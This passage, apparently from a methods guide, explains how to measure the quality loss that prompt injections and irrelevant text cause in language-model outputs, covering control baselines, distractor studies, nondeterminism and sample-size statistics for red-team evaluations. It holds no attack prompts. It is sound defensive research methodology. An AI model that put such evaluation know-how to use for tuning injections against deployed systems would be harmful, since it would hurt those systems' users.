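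Running the same prompt again would have been a weaker control than paraphrasing it. Yang and colleagues also drew ten answers to each original and each edited prompt, and compared the difference between the two sets with what chance would produce. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the difference was larger than chance would produce. Only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The two tests used different statistics, so the baseline may not account for all of the drop from 14 to 2. Still, a study that used only repeated runs as its control would have shown that the answers changed, but not that gender or style was the reason.

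The method can detect real effects. When the researchers swapped the gender words and then asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed 87% of its answers and the larger one 96%. Adding one year to the patient's age, which shouldn't affect that answer, changed very few answers.

A subtler effect also survived in Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, swapped the gender words and asked two Qwen3 models for the person's profession. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so this shift would move an evenly balanced answer from 50% to about 38%.) The models were usually so confident that the shift rarely changed the answer. For the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer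 only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, although the shift in log-odds was consistent across thousands of biographies.

### Direction and the choice of baseline

Most of these tests measure how much answers change, not whether they get worse. Suppose a paraphrase changes 14 answers in 100, 7 from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right, leaving accuracy the same. An injection could also change 14 answers, but with 12 going from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, lowering accuracy by 10 points. A test that compares flip rates would find no difference between the two. A study of quality loss should therefore compare the signed differences between conditions and treat the flip rate as extra information.

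The same issue weakens one of the negative results in *Compared to What?*. DiscrimEval is a set of decision scenarios for detecting demographic bias. On the larger Llama model, changing the person described from white to Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by an average of 1.0, enough to move a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. None of the 14 demographic changes exceeded the paraphrase baseline. But these tests, over 70 scenarios, compared only the amount of change, so they could miss a real bias if paraphrases pushed decisions up and down about equally while the change of race mostly pushed them up. Yang and colleagues claim only that the effects were indistinguishable from the baseline.

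Accuracy can also fail to reflect a shift towards one answer. In the AMBER benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, about two-thirds of the correct answers are "no". With an irrelevant sentence added, the model InternVL3 said "no" more often, and the share of true "yes" cases it recognised fell from 85.7% to 81.0%. Its overall accuracy still rose by half a point, because "no" was correct for most of the questions.

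One objection to the whole approach is that a researcher could make the effect look larger or smaller by choosing the baseline. Yang and colleagues used two baselines, paraphrases and a fixed added sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment." Colourful language changed the smaller model's answers about managing at home 26 percentage points more often than the fixed sentence did, and 17 points more often than paraphrases did. For the larger model, the differences were 10 and 2 points.

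They have good reason to prefer the paraphrase here. A harmless paraphrase that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers to this question, and one that changed 60% flipped 14%. The colourful edits typically rewrote about half the description, so adding one short sentence was too mild a comparison. But of the 196 edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 43 got a paraphrase of nearly the same size, and the rest of the paraphrases changed too little. This makes the baseline too lenient. That can't explain the negative results, but it may have slightly inflated the effect of colourful language.

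Paraphrases can also be too strict a baseline. A heavy rewording may alter the meaning, so some of the changes counted as harmless are correct responses to a different question. A real effect then has to be larger to stand out. Yang and colleagues accept this and argue only that a study needs some reference distribution, and that the details depend on the task.

The closest match for injected content is neutral text of the same length in the same position, because an injection adds text and doesn't reword the task. A paraphrase of the task is still useful as a second control. If the injection degrades outputs more than either control does, the conclusion doesn't depend on which one the reader prefers. The researcher should choose the main control before seeing the results.

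### More distractors, lower accuracy

Another way to test whether irrelevant text causes a loss is to vary its amount. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built the GSM-DC benchmark for this purpose in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* A program generates each arithmetic problem from a graph of quantities, in which links show how one quantity depends on others. The program marks the quantities needed for the answer, adds others that aren't needed, and writes them all as sentences in shuffled order. The added quantities can't change the right answer because none of the needed quantities depend on them.

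In the main experiment, six models attempted problems with 1 to 15 distractors and 2 to 5 reasoning steps, with 100 problems per condition. Step accuracy, the strictest score, counts a solution as correct only if every equation is right and uses quantities that the model has already worked out. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. The 95% interval for Grok-3-Beta's drop is about 12 to 36 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

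Yang, Huang and colleagues also fitted a curve in which the error rate grows as a power of the number of distractors. Grok's exponent was 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step ones, which they interpret as greater sensitivity to distractors when the reasoning is longer. An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate almost fourfold between one distractor and fifteen. Grok's step error rate on five-step problems rose only from 57% to 81%, so the curve doesn't fit the published endpoints.

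Final answers degraded less than the reasoning steps. The researchers attribute this to the fixed answer format that the models learned from five examples. The problems also use arithmetic modulo 5, so a random guess among the five possible answers is right about a fifth of the time. The size of the measured loss therefore depends on whether the judge grades the reasoning or only the final answer.

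A steady decline as the number of distractors increases is good evidence that the added sentences cause the loss. It doesn't show whether the harm comes from their content or their length, because fifteen distractors also make the problem much longer than one does. The experiment begins at one distractor, so the 24-point fall doesn't measure the loss relative to a problem with none.

### Separating length from content

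Testing the effect of length alone requires text with no content, which is hard to make. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) filled the input with up to 30,000 tokens of blank space. The relevant evidence stayed right before the question, so the distance between them couldn't explain any loss. Performance still fell, by up to 17% for a Mistral model and up to 20% for a Llama model, and the paper concluded that length itself is harmful.

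*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes this, arguing that blank or hidden text isn't neutral. In a test of finding information in a 32,000-token input, accuracy was 96% to 99% with ordinary neutral filler. When the researchers hid the same filler from the model but left the gap in place, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%. Such gaps never occur in training, so the paper attributes the loss to the unfamiliar input rather than its length.

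Blank space was even worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. A small Qwen model scored 59.1% with nothing added. With about 4,000 added tokens, it scored 57.5% with visible neutral filler, 53.9% with hidden filler and 36.0% with blank space. A tester who used blank space as the control text would have attributed a 23-point drop to length, and an injection of ordinary sentences might then have seemed to improve the score. The control text should therefore be ordinary prose. Even ordinary prose lowered the score by 1.6 points here, and the paper has no comparable MMLU result for longer visible filler.

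A similar control works with images. *Back to the Question* (2026) added irrelevant pictures to visual questions, then replaced each one with a black rectangle of the same size. This kept the input just as long but removed the content. If the pictures lower accuracy by $\Delta_{\text{picture}}$ and the rectangles by $\Delta_{\text{black}}$, the share of the loss due to content is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{picture}}-\Delta_{\text{black}}}{\Delta_{\text{picture}}}$$

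Averaged over several benchmarks, this share was between 69% and 81% for the three models tested. The calculation is the same subtraction as in the four-condition design, where the share due to content was 8/12, or 67%. A black rectangle may be an odd input, like blank space in a text. If so, it exaggerated the effect of length, and the true share due to content is higher.

A comparison can also keep the amount of text fixed and vary only its content. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) always used fifty distractors and varied how many of them a model could easily confuse with the right item. Accuracy was 100% with no confusable distractors, 67% with one and 33% with two. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, so the 67% has a 95% interval from about 38% to 88%. Chance can't easily explain the fall from 100% to 33%, but the size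 of each step is uncertain.

The effect was smaller with whole documents. *MUDDLE* (2026) compared documents on the same topic as the source with random documents of equal length. People first checked that the on-topic documents didn't contain the answer. For gpt-5-mini, accuracy with the random documents was about the same as with no distractors, while the on-topic documents lowered it. The paper describes the effect as small and dependent on the model, and treats it as an indication that needs a stronger test.

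Together, these studies suggest that ordinary unrelated text often degrades outputs only slightly and that text resembling the task degrades them more. Shi and colleagues saw the same pattern with on-topic sentences in arithmetic problems. The effect of neutral text still varies by model and task, so researchers have to measure it in each study and can't rely on a figure from another paper.

### Tests inside the model

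The work of Kukreja and colleagues goes a step further by intervening in the model's internal computation. They sort added text into five classes according to its relation to the question. For "The capital of Germany is", they report these changes in the model's raw score for "Berlin":

| Class | Added text | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Golden (gives the answer) | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
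| Related (same kind of fact) | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Random (a stray word) | "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant (another subject) | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Counterfactual (a false answer) | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

A longer sentence about computers lowered the score by 2.3, almost as much as the false answer did. These figures are for a single question, and the average effects varied by model. For Qwen2.5-7B, a short irrelevant sentence raised the score of the right answer by about 0.5 on average. When the researchers varied the length of the added text from 1 to 300 tokens, the damage stopped growing at around 50 tokens.

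Kukreja and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The researchers picked out heads that attended to the irrelevant text while contributing less to the right answer. In one causal test, they left the irrelevant text in the input but replaced the outputs of twenty such heads with the outputs from a clean run. In Llama 3.1 8B, this recovered 24% of the score lost to a short irrelevant sentence. Replacing the outputs of twenty other heads, chosen at random or matched on properties such as layer, recovered only 2% to 7%. This comparison serves the same purpose as control text, because it shows how much any intervention of that size would recover.

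A simpler intervention stopped about ten attention heads per model from attending to the added text at all. Across four sets of arithmetic and question-answering tasks, it recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text. That figure is somewhat uncertain because, for one of the four, a set of medical questions, the main results give a recovery of 63%, but an appendix that compares the interventions on identical cases gives 45%.

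The selected heads supported the right answer less when irrelevant text was present than when no text was added. The difference was much smaller when the baseline was neutral filler of exactly the same length, although the heads still promoted words from the irrelevant text. So some of the apparent effect of irrelevant content came from adding any text at all.

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the older, smaller GPT-2 XL. These are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The experiments don't include hostile text, so they provide evidence about distraction but little about hijacking.

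## Why repeated runs differ, and how many are needed

Even with well-matched conditions and a perfect judge, repeating the whole study would give a somewhat different quality loss. More runs average out only some of the variation between runs, so the right number depends on where the variation comes from.

### Sampling and seeds

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. Each token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one unusual choice early on can change the rest of the answer.

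The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output depends entirely on a starting number called the seed. Anyone running an open model on their own computer can fix the seed, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this controls only the sampling, not the numerical differences between runs. Commercial services usually don't offer a seed setting. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025), a study of how much reasoning scores vary, reports that most of the providers it used had none, and that a seed doesn't guarantee the same output after the provider changes its infrastructure.

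A fixed seed wouldn't help much anyway, because a tester who gets the same answer every time learns nothing more about the average over all the answers the model might give.

### Rounding at temperature zero

Temperature zero removes the random draw, but outputs can still differ because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

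These errors matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two answers by a model to the same question that were identical up to one word. For that word, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first answer. In the second, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have" instead of "know", and the answers diverged from there.

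Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature zero on twelve hardware configurations, varying the type of graphics processor (GPU), the number of GPUs and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across configurations when it ran in a less precise number format, and zero when it ran in the more precise FP32. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation in the less precise format was only about 1 point. The difference is partly due to the small size of AIME'24, where one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. Models that didn't reason at length varied by less than 2 points even on AIME'24, probably because shorter answers offer fewer chances to diverge.

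Yuan and colleagues say the order of the sums changes because of the timing of parallel calculations on the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published later in 2025, rejects this explanation. If the same GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times, the results are identical to the last digit. But servers process many users' requests in one batch, and the software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes. The rounding in one user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is, which that user can't see or control.

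*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that sending one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. With batch-invariant calculations, whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. Switching to these calculations increased the time for a test workload from 26 to 42 seconds.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that the software used to serve models has begun to adopt these methods, but they are slow. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs a reproducible answer can force its whole batch onto the slower calculations, cutting the server's throughput by 56%. The paper suggests this is why people use the methods mainly for debugging and verification. The methods also guarantee identical results only on the same device with the same software, and *DiFR* (2025) points out that real deployments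 often mix different devices and software. A red team testing a commercial service should therefore expect answers to vary at temperature zero.

### Agents, services and judges

Small differences between runs can grow when the model is an agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which the same model, at temperature zero, had to change part of the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check", which led to different first commands. One run searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

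The tools can also add variation, because a search engine may return different pages or a command may time out. Bjarnason and colleagues mention these possibilities but didn't measure them separately from variation in the model. A tester can estimate how much the tools contribute by replaying a fixed list of actions several times and checking whether the results change.

Providers also change their services without announcing it, so the order of the runs should be mixed. If a provider caches its answer to a prompt and returns it when the prompt is repeated, five apparent runs are really one. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) write in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that either caching or drift in the service would break their statistical model, and that they could not detect drift.

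Judges can also vary. Zhou and colleagues used the official judge of LeetCode, a website of programming problems, which rejects code that runs too slowly. These rejections made up 7.3% of all verdicts, and the same code might pass on one submission and fail on the next. In ReasonBENCH, a language model judged the answers on one of the six benchmarks, and Potamitis and colleagues warn that this judge may have caused some of the variation they attribute to the tested systems.

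Scoring the same outputs several times shows how much a judge varies. But generating new outputs and scoring each one once is usually a better way to reduce the error in the estimated loss, because it averages out the model's variation as well as the judge's.

### How much scores vary between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models on 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. They tested each model at two temperatures and in two scaffolds, the programs that give an agent its tools. Each of the twelve combinations made ten passes through the tasks, for a total of 60,000 agent runs. The share of tasks solved had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points between passes, and the best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

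Temperature zero didn't make the scores steadier. The standard deviation was the same or higher in all six comparisons, although ten passes are too few to conclude that it really rises. Potatmitis and colleagues found similar results for several reasoning methods at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. In the agent study, runs at temperature zero still diverged, but later. For the model DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference between two runs moved from token 5 to token 56.

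Temperature can also change output quality. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. If a product runs at temperature 1.0, testing it at zero effectively measures the quality loss in a different system.

Potatmitis and colleagues ran each configuration 30 times, testing ten reasoning methods on one model and twelve models with plain prompts. Their benchmarks had only about 50 to 109 tasks each. In 19 pairings of a benchmark with a model or method, the standard deviation was at least 4 points, higher than any in the agent study. On a set of multi-step questions, the best reasoning method outscored its nearest competitor in only 77% of comparisons between single runs.

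The smaller benchmarks explain much of the difference. If the tasks vary independently and the average within-task variance is $v$, one pass through $n$ tasks has a variance of $v/n$. A standard deviation of 1.8 points on 500 tasks therefore corresponds to 4 points on 100 tasks. Solving for $v$ gives $v = n \times \text{SD}^2$, which puts the within-task variance in the agent study between about 0.02 and 0.16. The maximum for a task scored 0 or 1 is 0.25, which occurs when the model succeeds half the time.

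Zhou and colleagues tested sixteen models on 99 recent LeetCode problems, with two prompts and five runs per problem, and measured within-task variances between about 0.01 and 0.09 with their more detailed prompt. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and problems that were mostly very easy or very hard for a given model, and they expect more variation at higher temperatures or with more problems of medium difficulty. DeepSWE-preview was less consistent, even in its better scaffold. In sets of five attempts, it solved about 53% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so chance determined whether a given attempt succeeded on the 37% it solved only some of the time.

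### The variance of an estimated loss

Suppose a study has $n$ tasks and gives each one $k$ clean runs and $k$ injected runs. For task $i$, let $\delta_i$ be the true loss and $D_i$ the measured one, which is the average clean score minus the average injected score. If all the runs are independent, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(D_i \mid \text{task } i)=\frac{v_{i,\text{clean}}+v_{i,\text{injected}}}{k}$$

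The variances add even though the scores are subtracted, because an error in either average changes the difference. For answers scored 0 or 1, the variance of a single run is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a good answer.

The true loss also differs from task to task. If the tasks are a random sample from a wider population in which the losses have variance $\tau^2$, the measured losses have a total variance of $\tau^2+(v_{\text{clean}}+v_{\text{injected}})/k$, where the $v$'s are now averages over tasks. The study's estimate $\hat L$ is the mean of $n$ measured losses, so its variance is

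$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat L)=\frac{\tau^2}{n}+\frac{v_{\text{clean}}+v_{\text{injected}}}{nk}$$

More runs per task reduce only the second term. With unlimited runs, a tester would know exactly how much the injection harms each of the ten tasks in a study, but would still be unsure how much it harms other tasks. Reducing that uncertainty, which is the first term, requires more tasks.

Between-task variance can be large even when the average effect is small. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, asked GPT-4o difficult science questions 100 times each, with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". The wording changed accuracy on single questions by up to 60 points, sometimes in favour of politeness and sometimes against it, but the differences balanced out over the whole set. A tester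 who ran only three of those questions, even a thousand times each, could have reported a large and apparently precise effect in either direction.

Zhou and colleagues calculated how much repeating runs can improve the precision of an ordinary benchmark score. GPT-4.1 solved about 60% of their problems. Its score has a standard error of 5.0 points with one run per problem, 4.5 with five, and 4.4 with unlimited runs. For the median model, unlimited runs would reduce the variance by a factor of only 1.34 and narrow the confidence interval by 14%.

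Someone planning an injection study might conclude that repeated runs are hardly worth paying for. But the between-task variance in that study comes from differences in difficulty, since GPT-4.1 nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails others. In an injection study, each task appears in both conditions, so its difficulty cancels out in the subtraction. What remains is $\tau^2$, the variance of the loss itself, which may be much smaller. The largest possible improvement from repetition is then

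$$1+\frac{v_{\text{clean}}+v_{\text{injected}}}{\tau^2}$$

If the two within-task variances add up to 0.35 and $\tau^2$ is 0.01, this factor is 36. Repetition can therefore help far more when measuring a loss than when measuring a score. It helps less if the injection ruins some tasks and does not affect others, because $\tau^2$ is then large.

### Claims about the tested tasks only

Sometimes the tested tasks are the only ones of interest. A company may have forty standard requests that its assistant must handle and want to know how much an injection degrades the responses to those forty. The tasks are not sampled from a larger set, so the first term drops out and the variance is $(v_{\text{clean}}+v_{\text{injected}})/(nk)$. With enough runs, the company can measure the average loss as precisely as it likes.

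The width of the confidence interval depends heavily on whether the claim is about the tested problems or about similar problems in general. For GPT-4.1's score on the 99 LeetCode problems, Zhou and colleagues got a 95% interval 4.1 points wide for the first claim and 18.2 points wide for the second. Treating all 495 runs as independent gave a width of 8.6 points, which is too wide for the first claim and too narrow for the second.

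The sample sizes that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend apply only to the tasks tested. They calculate how many passes are needed to detect a difference between two agents with 80% power at the 5% level, using the median standard deviation of 1.5 points. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 2 passes per agent, a 2-point difference takes 9, and a 1-point difference takes 36. These figures ignore how much the difference varies between tasks. If that variance were 0.01 and the claim covered similar software problems in general, detecting a 2-point difference would take 15 passes. With 500 tasks, no number of passes would give 80% power to detect a 1-point difference.

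Claims about a model's vulnerability are usually meant to apply beyond the test set, so most red-team studies should include the first term. Including it assumes that the tasks are a random sample, which they rarely are. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent public problems and call the wider interpretation an idealisation. Tasks written by the testers may differ from real use in ways that no standard error accounts for.

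### Disturbances shared by a whole session

The variance formula treats all the runs as independent, but a disturbance can affect every run in a session. Suppose a tester does all the clean runs on Monday and all the injected runs on Tuesday, and the service's quality each day is shifted by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. These shifts alone give the difference between the two days a standard deviation of 2.8 points.

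Suppose the study has 1,000 tasks and 20 runs per condition, with the same $\tau^2$ of 0.01 and within-task variances that add up to about 0.35. The formula gives a standard error of 0.5 points, but the true standard error is about 2.9. If the injection had no effect, a test using the smaller figure would give a significant result about 72% of the time. Adding runs on the same two days would make this worse, because the calculated standard error would shrink while the true one stayed almost the same.

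Interleaving the conditions cancels such a shift, but it doesn't remove a change in the loss itself, such as one caused by a provider trying out a filter for injected text on the day of the test. If the true loss varies between sessions with variance $\omega^2$ and the study spreads its runs evenly over $m$ sessions, the formula gains a third term, $\omega^2/m$, which only more sessions can reduce. A study run in a single afternoon can't estimate $\omega^2$. Repeating part of it on several days, preferably weeks apart, shows whether the loss is stable.

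Potatmitis and colleagues found some signs of disturbances that affect a whole pass. Differences between passes accounted for 1.2% of the variance in individual scores in the comparison of reasoning methods and 0.6% in the comparison of models. With benchmarks of this size, independent variation alone would produce about 0.3%. The excess is small and could come from a few unstable configurations, but even a small shared shift matters because adding tasks doesn't average it out.

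Repeated runs can also share the same rounding. On a private server that processes the same batches each time, five runs at temperature zero may be identical, giving an estimated within-task variance of zero. Yet different hardware might change many of the answers, as it did for Yuan and colleagues. The standard error includes most of this variation when the claim is about tasks in general, because rounding affects tasks in different directions and so looks like variation between tasks. But if the claim is only about the tested tasks, the standard error would be zero, which is badly wrong. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers at a temperature above zero or using FP32 for a single run at temperature zero.

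### Choosing the number of tasks and runs

For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the estimated loss must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true loss has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that, or 2.8 in all. If $\Delta$ is the smallest loss the study should be able to detect, its standard error can be at most $\Delta/2.8$. Putting this into the variance formula, with $2.8^2=7.84$, gives the number of tasks:

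$$n=\frac{7.84\left(\tau^2+\dfrac{v_{\text{clean}}+v_{\text{injected}}}{k}\right)}{\Delta^2}$$

Suppose a tester wants to detect a fall from 80% good outputs to 75%, so $\Delta$ is 0.05. If the tasks are of similar difficulty, the within-task variance is about 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for clean runs and 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 for injected ones. Differences in success rates between tasks make the true variances a little smaller, so these values overestimate the number of tasks needed. Let $\tau^2$ be 0.01, meaning the loss on a typical task is about 10 points above or below the average. The last column of the table assumes that writing and checking a new task costs as much as 20 runs.

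| Runs per task and condition | Tasks needed | Total runs | Total cost, in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,120 | 2,240 | 24,640 |
| 5 | 250 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| 20 | 86 | 3,440 | 5,160 |

Running each task once per condition requires the fewest runs in total, because every new task reduces both terms of the variance. This is the best choice when tasks are easy to get, for example when a program generates arithmetic problems or a large public benchmark already exists. But a task for an agent may need a simulated inbox, a set of documents and a program to check the result. If making each task costs as much as 20 runs, the design with 86 tasks costs a little over a fifth as much as the one with 1,120.

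Zhou and colleagues derive the most efficient number of runs for a benchmark score. The same calculation for a loss, with $c_{\text{task}}$ as the cost of a new task and $c_{\text{run}}$ as the cost of one run, gives

$$k^*=\sqrt{\frac{v_{\text{clean}}+v_{\text{injected}}}{2\tau^2}\times\frac{c_{\text{task}}}{c_{\text{run}}}}$$

In the example, $k^*$ is about 19 when a task takes as many resources as 20 runs and about 6 when it takes as many as 2. The exact number isn't critical, because total resource use changes slowly near the minimum.

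Five runs per condition is a sensible middle choice when a few hundred tasks are available. It also lets the tester estimate the within-task and between-task variances separately, which is impossible with one run. A single run per condition still gives a valid standard error for the average loss, but it doesn't show whether more runs would help, so Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem.

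A pilot gives only a rough value for $\tau^2$. The tester calculates the variance of the measured losses and subtracts the part due to variation between runs. If 40 tasks with five runs per condition give a variance of 0.08, and variation between runs accounts for 0.07 of it, the estimate of $\tau^2$ is 0.01. But with so few tasks, the variance estimate of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.018, so $\tau^2$ could be anywhere from zero to about 0.045.

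This uncertainty matters most for designs with many runs per task. If $\tau^2$ is really 0.04, the design with 20 runs needs 180 tasks instead of 86, while the design with one run needs only 8% more than planned. A tester who is unsure how unevenly the injection affects tasks should therefore plan for more tasks than the pilot suggests.

The number of tasks is often already fixed, as with the 97 user tasks in the original AgentDojo. Under the same assumptions, a study of that size with one run per condition has 80% power only for losses of about 17 points or more. Five runs per condition lower that threshold to 8 points, and twenty lower it to just under 5. For a claim about tasks in general, even unlimited runs couldn't lower it below about 3 points. Any loss that reaches significance in an underpowered study will tend to be overestimated.

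If the claim is only about the tested tasks, the sample size is the total number of runs, $nk$. Detecting the fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 runs in each condition, either as 50 tasks with 22 runs each or as 218 tasks with five runs each.

Results on very easy and very hard tasks vary less from run to run, so fewer such tasks are needed. With a within-task variance of 0.05 in each condition, close to what Zhou and colleagues measured for many models, detecting the 5-point loss would take about 345 tasks with one run per condition, or 94 with five. Filling a test with such tasks may not help, though, because a model that always fails a task can't get worse on it, so the average loss may shrink too.

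A study with several conditions has to be large enough to detect the smallest difference the tester wants to explain. In the invented results, the clean, control and injected runs scored 80%, 76% and 68%. With five runs per condition and a $\tau^2$ of 0.01 for each comparison, detecting the total loss of 12 points would take 47 tasks, detecting the 8 points due to the injection's content would take about 110, and detecting the 4 points due to added text would take about 385. With only 47 tasks, the tester could probably show that the injection lowers performance but would have little chance of showing that harmless text of the same length also does.

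## Estimating the effect from a small number of tasks

Red teams often have fewer tasks than the sample-size formula requires. Suppose a team has 20 tasks and gives each one five clean runs and five injected runs. An error-free judge marks 80 of the 100 clean runs as good, but only 68 of the 100 injected runs. The estimated quality loss is 12 percentage points. The strength of this evidence depends on how the 12 lost successes are distributed across the tasks.

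### One pair of totals, two data sets

The simplest analysis treats all 200 runs as independent. If the injection had no effect, both conditions would have the same success rate, best estimated as 148 out of 200, or 74%. The standard error of the difference would then be

$$\sqrt{0.74\times 0.26\times\left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}\right)}\approx 0.062$$

The observed loss is 1.93 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

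This calculation uses only the totals, and very different data sets can have the same totals. Here are two, with the number of tasks that lost each number of successes out of five:

| Successes lost | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, tasks | 1 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Case B, tasks | 0 | 17 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

(A loss of −1 means that one more run was good with the injection than without it.)

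A better analysis reduces each task to one number, its clean success rate minus its injected success rate, and treats the 20 numbers as the sample. The standard error of the mean is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{20}$. Because 20 tasks give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, the 95% interval uses the t distribution and extends 2.09 standard errors on either side of the mean instead of 1.96.

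In Case A the standard error is 4.2 points, the interval runs from 3 to 21 points, and the p-value is about 0.010. In Case B the standard error is 7.0 points, the interval runs from −3 to 27 points, and the p-value is about 0.10. The first analysis therefore overstated the uncertainty in Case A and understated it in Case B.

It was too cautious about A because it counted differences in task difficulty as noise, although they cancel out in the subtraction. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same pairing for comparing two models on the same questions. In its worked example, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the paper states that pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third. Its own formula gives a half, which would lower the number of questions needed in a later example from 969 to about 730.

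It understated the uncertainty in Case B because two tasks account for ten of the twelve lost successes. The loss on the other 18 tasks is only 2.2 points. Removing the two worst tasks from Case A still leaves a loss of 7.8 points. A different sample of 20 tasks might have included none of the fragile kind found in Case B, or four, which would have changed the estimated loss.

Case B is still very strong evidence that the injection affected the tested tasks. Two of them went from five good runs out of five to none. If the injection made no difference to such a task, its five good runs would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the ten, and the chance that all five would be clean runs is 1 in 252. If the third affected task went from five good runs to three, and every other task either always passed or always failed, shuffling the labels "clean" and "injected" within each task would produce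 a total difference of 12 or more good runs, in either direction, about 7 times in a million.

This calculation assumes that the runs of a task are independent. If they are, the injection does degrade the output on some tasks. The team doesn't know how common such tasks are outside its sample, and can find out only by testing more tasks.

### Clustered standard errors

Researchers who want to keep the individual runs in the analysis can use clustered standard errors, which Miller takes from the social sciences. For a paired comparison, let $d_i$ be the difference between one clean run and one injected run of the same task, $\bar d$ the average difference, and $N$ the number of such pairs. Then

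$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

where $c$ is a cluster, here a task. The formula adds up the deviations within each task before squaring them. If they all point the same way, their sum is large and so is the standard error. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

In Case A, the task that lost three successes contributes $(3-5\times0.12)^2=5.76$. The sum over all 20 tasks is 16.8, so the standard error is $\sqrt{16.8}/100$, or 4.1 points. The standard error in Case B is 6.8 points. Both are slightly smaller than the figures from the task averages because this version of the formula has no small-sample correction. Using these standard errors with the normal distribution (multiplier 1.96) gives p-values of 0.003 and 0.08, which both overstate the evidence.

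When every task has the same number of runs, clustering by task has no benefit over averaging by task. Clustering matters more when the tasks come in groups, such as five questions about each of four documents. An injection in one document may affect all five of its questions, so the document is the cluster. Miller tested Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, the clustered error was almost twice the ordinary one.

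The method fails when there are few clusters, because the formula then tends to give standard errors that are too small. Twenty questions about four documents, for example, provide only four independent observations. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), a paper on planning evaluations, cites Bell and McCaffrey's bias correction and Cameron, Gelbach and Miller's bootstrap for clustered errors as remedies. Neither makes four documents representative of documents in general.

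### Resampling whole tasks

The bootstrap can also estimate the uncertainty if it resamples whole tasks, each with all its runs, rather than single runs. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library that does this for any kind of cluster.

The middle 95% of the resampled losses runs from roughly 4 to 20 points for Case A and from 0 to 27 points for Case B. About 4% of the resamples in Case B contain none of the three affected tasks, so their estimated loss is zero.

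Resampling individual runs would repeat the mistake of the first analysis. Resampling tasks is also limited, because it can only reuse tasks already in the sample. If the 20 tasks include none that the injection ruins, every resample will also show no loss.

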